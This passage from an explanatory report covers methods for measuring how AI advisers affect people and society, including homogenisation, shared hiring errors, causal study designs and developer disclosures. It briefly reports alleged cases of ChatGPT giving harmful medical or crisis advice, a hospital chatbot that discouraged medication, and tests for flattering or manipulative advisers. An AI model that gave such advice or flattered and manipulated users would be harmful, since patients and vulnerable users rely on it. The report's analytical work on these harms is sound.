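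The formula describes estimates made just after the advice. To measure lasting beliefs, researchers would ask users and a control group the same questions months later, without the adviser, and compare the spread of answers. Much of the effect of a single conversation might have disappeared by then, as it did in the British persuasion experiments. People who consult an adviser every day would keep hearing the same view, so results from single conversations may not apply to them.

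### When is agreement good?

If 200 doctors stop prescribing a useless drug because their AI adviser explains that it doesn't work, their prescriptions become more alike and their patients are better off. A measure of homogenisation should not count this as harm.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, respond to this problem by defining variety separately for eight types of task. These are some of them:

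| Task | What should vary |
|---|---|
| A question with one correct answer | Nothing |
| A mathematics problem | The method, but not the answer |
| A question about history | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Elements such as plot, genre and setting |
| Advice or opinions | The views or perspectives |

In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Scores from LLM judges given the relevant definition correlated with these judgments at roughly 0.9, compared with roughly 0.8 for embeddings. The study left out mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the expertise to judge them.

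Many requests for advice belong to more than one category. Someone who asks whether to have knee surgery needs the correct complication rate, which should be the same in every answer. They also need help deciding whether the operation is worth the pain, and answers to that question can reasonably differ. An evaluator would have to score the two parts separately.

Even when a question has a correct answer, some disagreement can be useful. Suppose 100 analysts forecast a country's wheat harvest, and their errors are independent and typically 20 units. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the average forecast is typically off by 2 units. If all the analysts adopt an adviser's forecast that is typically off by 10 units, each analyst's typical error halves, but the error of the average rises fivefold. In practice the loss would be smaller, because people's errors are never fully independent.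 *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* notes, for example, that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates.

Variety also helps people discover which option is best. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* illustrates this by simulating 1,000 people who take turns choosing between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares one record, a run of bad luck can make them all abandon the better option, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups with separate records identified the better option more often. The hypothetical hospital has the same problem once all its doctors settle on one treatment. The paper adds that large platforms such as Google experiment with less-favoured results, and an adviser could do the same.

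A diversity score doesn't show which ideas have disappeared. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, argue that similar outputs aren't a problem in themselves and that evaluators should track which topics gain or lose prominence. They sort models' proposals for dealing with climate change into 48 topics and compare how often each appears before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It matters a great deal whether the missing topics are good or bad ideas.

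### The same people rejected everywhere

Outcome homogenisation means that the same people receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker, more often than independent errors would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it with a ratio:

ratio = share of people whom every decision-maker rejects ÷ product of the decision-makers' rejection rates

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, all three employers reject about 8 of the applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%).

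| Employers' errors | Applicants whom all three reject | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 (0.8%) | 1 |
| Partly shared | 40 (4%) | 5 |
| Identical | 200 (20%) | 25 |

Each employer is right about 80% of applicants in every row, so an audit of any one of them would find no difference.

The highest possible ratio depends on the rejection rates. If each of three employers rejected half the applicants, identical decisions would give a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.125 = 4. A ratio of 4 is therefore the worst possible result in this market but could be fairly mild in another, so researchers should also report how many people receive only rejections.

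In tests by Bommasani and colleagues, training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people more often. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Evaluators therefore can't infer outcome homogenisation solely from the fact that several employers use products based on the same model.

The best real-world evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position either recommended them or didn't. The employers made the final decision but usually rejected people who weren't recommended.

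On average, the algorithms declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have received no recommendation. The actual share was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, it was 4%, which was also higher than chance. (The study's own baseline is more careful than this rough calculation, because it uses each position's actual rate.)

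The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But under realistic assumptions about where people apply, applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed 10 if the decisions had been independent.

It's harder to say how much of this is due to the shared vendor. The researchers compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the independent baseline, but its applications were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working independently would reject some of the same people. The later study did not test whether the rejected applicants would have been good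 at the jobs, and a ratio above 1 is evidence of shared errors only to the extent that the rejections were wrong.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* objects that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. This is a good reply to the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment. It works less well for loans or medical referrals, because their number isn't always fixed. Even when the number is fixed, it matters if the same ten people lose out every year because of the same mistake.

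### Correlated errors and shared outages

Systemic fragility arises when many institutions depend on similar advisers, so that one fault can affect all of them at once. Using different models offers some protection, but less than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

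Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers that people would often choose too. But the cause makes little difference to someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first. Suppose both chatbots are wrong on the same 5 of 100 questions. If they agree on 60% of those, they give the same wrong answer 3 times, and the user will probably take each one as confirmation.

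Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Random ranking is an unrealistic comparison, since firms should agree to some extent about who is qualified, but the result shows that different models can exclude many of the same people.

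One reason different models may reject the same people is that they often learn from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of qualified people missing from the shared training data. Every model may then reject them, even if all the models are accurate overall. For example, if the group makes up one in 1,000 people and the data cover 1,000 people chosen at random, there is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group. If three employers each collected their own sample of that size, the chance that all three samples missed the group would be only 5%. If a shared sample missed the group, training three different models on it would not help, because none of them would have any evidence about the group.

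Shared outages require a different measurement, because a system's reliability score doesn't show how many organisations lose it at once. Suppose 50 hospitals each have a separate adviser that is down 1% of the time. Usually at most one hospital is affected, and its neighbours can take urgent patients. If all 50 use the same adviser, with the same 1% downtime, they all lose it together for a total of about three and a half days a year.

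To measure this risk, a health authority would need to record which hospitals use which adviser, and which advisers run on the same model or cloud provider. It could then switch the adviser off in a planned exercise and see how many hospitals can still treat patients safely. A shared error may go undetected for much longer than an outage, because hospitals making the same error will agree when they compare decisions.

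### Tracking variety across a society

Experiments with a few hundred people can't show whether a whole society's ideas are becoming narrower. The most relevant evidence comes from science. Hao and colleagues (2026), cited by Deng and colleagues, analysed more than 41 million research papers and found that AI tools made individual scientists more productive but reduced the range of topics that science as a whole explored.

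The scale is impressive, but AI tools include data-analysis software as well as advisers. Scientists also choose whether to use these tools, and those who work on popular topics with plenty of data may find them more useful. Their choice of topic would then partly explain why they use AI. The finding covers only what scientists publish, and they may still hold many different views about which questions matter.

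Comparisons of AI-written and human-written text are less informative about society. Inoshita and colleagues describe a study by Moon and colleagues (2025) of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. This suggests that admissions essays would become more alike if applicants submitted GPT-4's text unchanged, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

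Measuring the same kind of text every year would track such changes better. A research funder, for example, could draw 1,000 grant applications at random from each year since 2015, keeping the samples equal because the number of applications may have grown. It could then calculate the number of distinct topics and the Vendi score, using the same embedding model throughout. The years before chatbots would show whether variety was already falling. Fields that adopted AI at different times would provide a comparison, but only a rough one, because researchers who never use a chatbot still read and imitate colleagues who do. The funder should also remove names and publish only totals, so that nobody can use the data to police what individual researchers think.

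The results could distinguish changes in ideas from changes in style. Suppose the Vendi score of the full applications falls from 140 to 110 over five years, but the number of distinct topics stays the same. The most likely explanation would be that applicants are using chatbots to polish their prose. If the number of topics also fell, and fell most in the fields that adopted AI first, the funder would have a better reason to worry about the range of research it supports.

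## Attributing later effects to an adviser

If research proposals become less varied after chatbots spread, a funder still has to find out whether the chatbots caused the change. An adviser's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual:

effect of the adviser = outcome with the adviser − outcome the same people would have had without it

Nobody can observe the same people both with and without the adviser at the same time. Researchers have to estimate the missing outcome from other people, or from the same people at another time, and a poor comparison gives a wrong answer however much data they have.

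### Three questions about cause

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. Someone who blames AI for a death like this could be making any of three claims, which answer different questions:

1. Does medical advice from chatbots cause deaths on average?
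2. Does ChatGPT cause deaths that would not happen if people used something else?
3. Did ChatGPT cause this woman's death?

Chatbots might save lives on average even if one of them killed this woman, or they might be dangerous on average and have played no part in her death.

Whether ChatGPT in particular does harm depends on what people would use instead. If they would get the same schedule from another chatbot, withdrawing ChatGPT would not prevent the harm. The choice of comparison group therefore matters. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), for example, compares Reddit users who engaged with AI companions with users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants, and people who had used neither. The comparison with chatbot users comes closest to isolating the effects specific to companions. But all these people chose what to use, so the groups may have differed from the start.

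### Why later effects are hard to trace

When people choose whether to use an adviser, comparing users with non-users can even get the direction of its effect wrong. In *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak and colleagues (2024) offered GPT-4 to a random 3,581 of the 5,831 students in a free online programming course. The offer lowered participation in an optional exam from 48.4% in the control group to 44.1% among students offered GPT-4. Yet within the group that had the offer, 62.4% of students who used GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who didn't. Keen students were probably more likely both to try GPT-4 and to take the exam.

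Interference causes a different error, which occurs when the adviser also affects the comparison group. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares researchers who write with AI with researchers who don't, but some of the non-users have co-authors who use it. If AI helps them through their co-authors, the comparison understates its effect. In a trial, people in the control group can also use a chatbot on their own phones. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-running trial of personalised chatbots, asked participants how often they used AI elsewhere and repeated the analysis with their answers included. The main results held, though people don't always report their use accurately.

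The longer an effect takes to appear, the more time other causes have to contribute to it. In the Chinese school study, exam losses took two years to reach their full size, and during that time students also changed teachers, friends and phones. People also drop out of long studies, and those who leave may be the ones the adviser affected most.

The adviser also changes during a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version so that every participant gets the same treatment. This makes the result easier to interpret, but by the time it is published, people may be using a different model. OpenAI has removed GPT-4o, the subject of several of the best trials, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (2026).

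Unless the model version is held fixed, researchers may confuse a change in the model with a change in its users. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked reviews of the companion app Character AI to the version available at the time, but did not follow individual users. If reviews get worse after an update, the update may have upset people, or different people may have started writing reviews. The rise in disempowerment potential in Claude's logs could also come from a change in either the model or its users.

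Rare harms require enormous trials. Suppose a serious harm affects 1 in 1,000 people without the adviser (p₁) and 2 in 1,000 with it (p₂). The usual formula is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the rise (its power). The trial therefore needs about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in total, to distinguish roughly 24 cases in one group from 47 in the other. Among 10 million users, the same rise would harm 10,000 more people. Few researchers could afford such a trial. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who named time, funding and access to participants as the main barriers to studying people at all.

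Finally, the person and the adviser often make a decision jointly, which makes credit assignment hard. In the earlier case of the patient with a penicillin allergy, the doctor could have prevented the harm by mentioning the allergy, and the adviser could have prevented it by asking. Both failures were necessary for the harm, so it makes little sense to call one of them 60% of the cause.

An experiment can still measure what would change if the adviser behaved differently. Suppose 10 in 1,000 such patients have a reaction. If the adviser asks about allergies, the number falls to 2. An alert on the doctor's screen alone also lowers it to 2, and both together lower it to 1. The adviser's question then prevents 8 reactions per 1,000 patients in a hospital without alerts, but only 1 in a hospital with them. The adviser's contribution depends on what everyone else does, so a figure from one hospital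 may be wrong for another.

### A trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran one of the few trials that followed people after they received personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned eight ninths of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships. The rest, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% came back two to three weeks later.

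By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The share was slightly higher if the chatbot had seen their personal details (77.7% versus 73.6%). People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice.

The 75.6% doesn't measure the chatbot's effect on behaviour, because someone it advised to see a doctor might have gone anyway. The hobby group doesn't show what people would have done without that advice, because its members got different advice, for instance about games they might enjoy. The 16-point gap shows that people were more likely to report following advice after talking about a personal problem than after talking about a hobby, perhaps partly because they got more advice.

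To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of people with similar problems and no adviser. Suppose an adviser tells people with insomnia to go to bed at a regular time, and 75% start doing so, but so do 60% of those without an adviser. The advice then raised the share by 15 percentage points, even though 75% of the advised group appeared to follow it.

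The control group matters even more for well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of mood and health. At the follow-up, the groups did not detectably differ, and both had roughly returned to their starting scores. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that personal advice had no additional benefit over casual conversation, a conclusion the design can support.

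The trial can't show that advice does nothing for well-being, because everybody talked to a chatbot. Both kinds of conversation helped if people without a chatbot would have become a little less happy over those weeks, and both did harm if those people would have become happier. A third group with no chatbot would have distinguished these possibilities. The hobby group was still a sensible choice for separating the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of a pleasant chat.

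People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. However, the difference was at least as large in the hobby group, and people were not randomly assigned to follow the advice. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better for other reasons.

In the trial, around 6% to 8% of participants in each condition developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or got noticeably worse. The rates were similar whatever people had talked about, but without a control group, these individual cases could easily have looked like harm caused by the advice.

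The trial is weak evidence about serious harm. An extra filter replaced potentially harmful replies, which about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen. The trial also tested only one short conversation. If serious harm occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the sample would have contained about two cases.

### Developers who would not work without AI

A trial needs people willing to go without the adviser, and they are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this problem in February. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools. That August it began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

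More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. Another compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

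| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Later study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate how much AI helped, and calls them an unreliable signal, because developers can hold back the tasks where AI would help most. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 90% on the other four, for an average of 42%. If she holds back the four because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the trial will find a saving of only 10%, since it randomises only the tasks she submits.

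The same problem could make skill loss look smaller than it is, because people who can barely work without an adviser have the most reason to avoid a trial that takes it away.

METR is considering several changes. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply, and assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from holding any back. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also help with held-back tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants. Questionnaires avoid the problem, but they rely on people's guesses. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how inaccurate such guesses had been before.

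### Designs for each obstacle

Researchers can often estimate an adviser's effect without forcing anyone to use it or give it up. These designs each deal with some of the obstacles, and each depends on an assumption:

| Design | Main obstacle it addresses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage a random group to use the adviser | Self-selected use | The encouragement has no effect except through use |
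| Release it in some regions first | Self-selected use, and rare harms if there are millions of users | The regions would otherwise have changed in parallel |
| Study an outage or ban | People who refuse to give up AI | Nothing else relevant happened at the same time |
| Give it to different shares of whole groups | Interference | The groups don't affect each other |
| Use early outcomes as proxies | Delay | The early change predicts the late one |

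Changes in the adviser's version remain a problem for all of them. The best remedy is to record which version each person used and repeat the study on newer versions.

### Encouraging people at random

Suppose researchers send reminders about an AI adviser to a random half of a company's staff. Without reminders, 40% use it. With them, 60% do, and the average score on a later unaided test is 1 point lower. The reminders changed nothing for the 40% who would have used the adviser anyway or for the 40% who never would. The whole fall must therefore come from the remaining 20%:

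effect of use = change in average score ÷ change in use = −1 ÷ 0.20 = −5 points

*Constrained Design of a Binary Instrument in a Partially Linear Model* (2024) gives the general version of this formula. It requires four assumptions:

- Chance decided who got the reminders.
- The reminders affected scores only by changing who used the adviser.
- They did not make anyone stop using it.
- One person's use did not affect another person's score.

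If distraction from the reminders lowered everyone's score by half a point, only the remaining half point would be due to use of the adviser, and the effect of use would be 2.5 points. The estimate also applies only to people whose use depends on the reminders. Enthusiasts, who use the adviser with or without reminders, might have lost far more.

The programming course shows how the assumption about reminders can fail. Only 14.2% of the students offered GPT-4 used it before the exam. If the offer had lowered exam participation only through these users, it would have lowered their participation by 4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about 30 percentage points. About 93% of them would then have taken the exam without GPT-4, compared with only 48% of the control group. More likely, the offer itself discouraged students who never used the tool from taking the exam, perhaps because it told them that AI makes programming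 easier. Nie and colleagues separate this "advertisement effect" from the effect of use, and estimate that GPT-4 raised its users' exam scores by 6.8 points. That estimate should be treated with caution because the offer also changed who took the exam.

A hospital experiment in China fits the assumptions better. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot when they booked an appointment, and 17% of them used it before the visit. The chatbot tended to warn against medicines and encourage tests. It attached a caution to 69.7% of its general mentions of medication, but recommended tests without caution 94.5% of the time.

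| | Average without adjustment for use | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

Two patients with the same complaint could therefore leave with different treatment because one had talked to a chatbot. It is unclear whether this was harmful. Chinese hospitals often overprescribe, so some patients may have avoided drugs they didn't need, while others may have missed useful drugs or had unnecessary tests.

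The experiment also shows why joint decisions are hard to attribute. The patient brought the chatbot's advice, but the doctor wrote the prescription, and the advice had an effect mainly when doctors said they were open to patients' input. It changed little when doctors insisted on their authority. Chen and colleagues also gave patients' opening messages to six other models. All six recommended tests freely, but when they mentioned a medicine, the share of mentions that recommended it without any caution ranged from 10% to 56%. Another adviser could therefore easily have a different effect on prescriptions.

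Encouragement has to change use by a reasonable amount. In a large experiment, AI feedback for scientists raised their later use of AI from 14.2% to only 15.0% (*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026)). Dividing the difference in outcomes by this 0.008 difference in use would multiply any error in the outcome difference by 125, so encouragement this weak would be nearly useless for estimating how AI use affects people.

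### Releases, bans and outages

Companies often release a product in one region before another. Researchers can then compare how outcomes change in each, a method called difference-in-differences. If complaints rise by 10% in regions with a new adviser and by 8% in regions without it, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points.

Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) analysed 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the release and the 11 weeks after it. The wording of petitions changed significantly, but the petitions did no better. The study estimates the effect of access to the tool, so it avoids comparing people who chose to use it with people who didn't. However, eleven weeks is too short to show slow changes in how people write or campaign, and people in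 regions without the tool could still have used ChatGPT.

Researchers can also study what happens when a ban takes AI away. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, which let researchers compare Italian programmers with similar ones elsewhere. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), Italian open-source developers became 6.4% less productive during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. The comparison didn't rely on people volunteering to give up AI, so it avoided the problem of refusals in METR's trial.

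The true effect on ChatGPT's users may have been larger. *AI and jobs* (2025), discussing another study of the ban, points out that not all developers had used ChatGPT and that some could get around the block with a VPN. The ban was also short, and a fall in output after a sudden removal doesn't show that anyone had lost skill.

Outages are more frequent than bans and usually come without warning. *AIDA* (2026) is a registry of AI outages that researchers can use in this way. In its first application, people who build automated cryptocurrency trading programs released fewer new ones in the first days of an AI disruption and partly caught up on the third day. The result didn't change when the analysis controlled for cloud outages, which sometimes take down AI services and could delay releases by themselves. Researchers could also use the registry to study advisers, for example by checking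 whether doctors order more tests on days when their chatbot is down. But outages last hours, so they are poorly suited to studying effects that take months.

Chance also affects every conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) discusses how to use this randomness to estimate how a feature of an answer, such as empathy, affects users. Researchers have to compare people who asked similar questions, since a question about grief gets a more empathetic answer than one about tax. The trial of the agent with a hidden lean deliberately introduced randomness for the same purpose, using coin flips.

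### Randomising whole groups

If people influence each other, researchers can randomise groups and vary the share of members who get the adviser. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) illustrates the method with a cash-transfer programme in Malawi, which offered money to none, a third, two thirds or all of the eligible schoolgirls in an area. Researchers can test whether the money affected girls who weren't offered it by comparing those in areas where others had offers with those in areas where nobody did.

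The same design would suit the question of whether an adviser makes doctors' choices more alike. Suppose researchers assign some hospitals no adviser and give it to a third of the doctors in others:

| Doctors | Share who choose drug A |
|---|---|
| In hospitals with no adviser | 50% |
| Without the adviser, in hospitals where a third have it | 58% |
| With the adviser, in the same hospitals | 70% |

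In the second set of hospitals, doctors with the adviser are 20 points above the hospitals that have none, and colleagues who never used it are 8 points above. A trial within the second set would therefore find an effect of only 12 points. Hospitals where everyone has the adviser might shift further still. The drawback of comparing hospitals is that the number of hospitals limits the precision of the results, so adding more doctors to the same few hospitals helps very little.

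Chen and colleagues used a simpler version. They first randomly assigned 117 doctors to a group whose patients might get the chatbot and 62 to a group whose patients never would. Then they offered the chatbot to half of the first group's patients. Patients without the chatbot received similar care from both groups of doctors, so there was no sign that doctors had changed their habits. However, patients used the chatbot before only about one in twelve visits to doctors in the first group. Doctors might react quite differently if most of their patients arrived with a chatbot's opinion.

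### Early signs of late effects

An adviser may take years to erode people's judgment, so researchers can measure an early outcome that should predict the later one, such as how often people still attempt a problem before asking. This works only if the early measure captures most of the ways the adviser affects the later outcome. If an adviser makes doctors worse both by reducing their practice and by lowering their confidence, counting hours of practice will miss part of the harm.

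The available trials suggest that early results can overstate or understate later effects. In the UK trial, the early difference in well-being disappeared within weeks. In the Chinese schools, a small initial loss became large. Early effects from the same experiment can also differ in how well they predict later ones. Among the hospital patients, the extra testing partly persisted in the months after the experiment, at 1.6 points, while the fall in prescriptions faded.

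An adviser's later effects may also depend on when people use it. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) analysed a phone app that randomly sent prompts to walk. A prompt at the start of the study seemed to add 344 steps a day in week six, while later prompts seemed to add fewer. The average effect was 69 steps and could be due to chance. By analogy, the first weeks with an adviser might shape a trainee's habits more than the following year, and a study of established users would miss this.

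A practical approach is to run one long trial with both early and late measurements, then use the early ones to judge new versions of the adviser, occasionally rechecking that they still predict the late ones.

### Did the adviser cause this person's harm?

Even a perfect trial gives an average, whereas a court has to decide about one person. A common bridge between them is the relative risk, which is the risk with the adviser divided by the risk the same people would have had without it. From this, one can calculate the share of cases among users that would not have occurred otherwise, called the excess fraction:

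excess fraction = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If an adviser raises the risk of some harm from 2 to 3 per 1,000 users, the relative risk is 1.5 and the excess fraction is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%. If it doubles the risk, the excess fraction is 50%.

Some American courts have treated a doubling of risk as a threshold, because a civil claimant usually has to show that a cause is more likely than not. Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 ruling that a relative risk above two meant a better than even chance that a swine flu vaccination had caused a given case of a nerve disease. The blog also lists a 1999 appeal decision that rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis.

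The excess fraction can be far below the probability that the adviser contributed to a particular case. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, illustrate this with soldiers exposed to radiation. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused 6 cases and played no part in the other 18. Or it may have made all 24 soldiers ill five years earlier than they would have been without it. It would then have contributed to every case, even though 18 of the soldiers would still have become ill within the 20 years. The numbers are the same either way, so we can't tell which is true without knowing how radiation causes leukaemia.

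In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If such advice mostly makes emergencies happen sooner, a study that counts emergencies over several years could miss most of the harm.

Advice can also prevent harm, which makes the excess fraction even less informative. Suppose a chatbot sends 20 people to hospital in time and persuades 20 others to stay at home when they shouldn't. The total number of emergencies is unchanged, so the relative risk is 1 and the excess fraction is zero, even though 20 people came to harm because of the chatbot.

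Evidence about the individual can outweigh any of these figures. In the epilepsy case, it would matter whether the woman followed the schedule, whether she had already decided to stop her medication, and what she would have done if ChatGPT had refused to help. Chat logs and medical records might settle some of these questions. A relative risk for chatbot users in general would be a poor guide to the risk for someone with epilepsy who had received a tapering schedule.

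The right counterfactual also depends on the legal claim. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. The relevant comparison is the same conversation with a more safely designed chatbot, since a comparison with a world without chatbots would not show whether the design was at fault. Even if a safer design would have prevented the death, a court would still have to decide whether the company had a duty to prevent the harm and how much responsibility others share.

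## Using the measures before and after release

A developer has to decide whether to release an AI adviser before anyone has used it for long, so the evidence available then covers only effects that appear quickly. Atrophy and homogenisation usually take longer to appear.

### What each measure can justify

| Measure | When | What it can reveal | What a bad result could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
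| Behaviour scores | Before release, within days | Flattery, pressure or doing the user's work in test conversations | Retraining the model or delaying it |
| Short trials with people | Before release, within weeks | Overreliance, changed beliefs, early drops in unaided performance | Changing the default behaviour, or keeping the adviser out of a risky use |
| Conversation logs | After release, within days | Signs of harm in real use | An investigation, or reversing an update |
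| Panels of users who take regular tests | After release, over months or years | Atrophy and lasting changes in belief | New rules for use in schools or hospitals |
| Population indicators | After release, over years | Loss of variety, dependence on one supplier | Buying from several suppliers, or funding better studies |

Actions with greater downsides should require stronger evidence. If an update makes an adviser flatter its users twice as often in tests, the developer can delay the update without proof that it would harm anyone's relationships, because a short delay does little harm. Banning the adviser from schools would take it away even from students who learn from its explanations, so a regulator should first seek results from a trial or panel study that ends with an exam taken without the adviser. Population indicators are a poor basis for penalising one company, because they don't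 show which adviser caused a change, or whether any did.

A staged release can provide some long-term evidence before everyone has the new version. Suppose an adviser has 10 million users. The developer gives the new version to a random 500,000 and keeps another random 500,000 on the old one. It invites both groups to take a short unaided test every month. If 1% of each group agrees, 5,000 people per group would take part, well above the 1,600 needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The test would show whether the new version is worse for skills than the old one, but not whether people would be better off with neither.

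### What developers report

Developers usually publish some test results with a new model, in a document called a model card or system card. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, reviewed 186 such release reports and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enough information to understand the result in context. The scores covered seven topics:

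- bias
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a study of bias counted towards bias, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was.

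The survey's seven topics don't include overreliance, atrophy, manipulation or homogenisation. Reuel and colleagues left out effects on people and society because these depend on how an organisation deploys the model, so the survey doesn't show how many developers test for them. But it would be surprising if developers covered these effects well while reporting so little on topics they can study without users.

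Some reporting has become worse. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent release in the survey. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews is a small sample, but the remark fits the pattern in the reports. Sensitive content, which can embarrass a company, received the most consistent coverage, while only 8% of release reports mentioned the labour of labellers and moderators.

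Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. A university doesn't need the developer's permission to recruit students, give them a public chatbot and then test them without it. But it can't read the developer's logs or randomise which version people get. For evidence that requires either, the public depends on what the developer chooses to study and publish.

Developers have begun to test for emotional reliance, a kind of dependence that is different from losing a skill. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for such reliance on ChatGPT. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. These figures describe the model's responses, so they don't show whether users became less dependent.

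In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would assess its models from inside the company. The stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, not effects on users' skills or beliefs, though the same arrangement could be used to study those effects.

### Manipulation in company frameworks

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this results in additional harm at a severe scale, compared with a world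 without generative AI.

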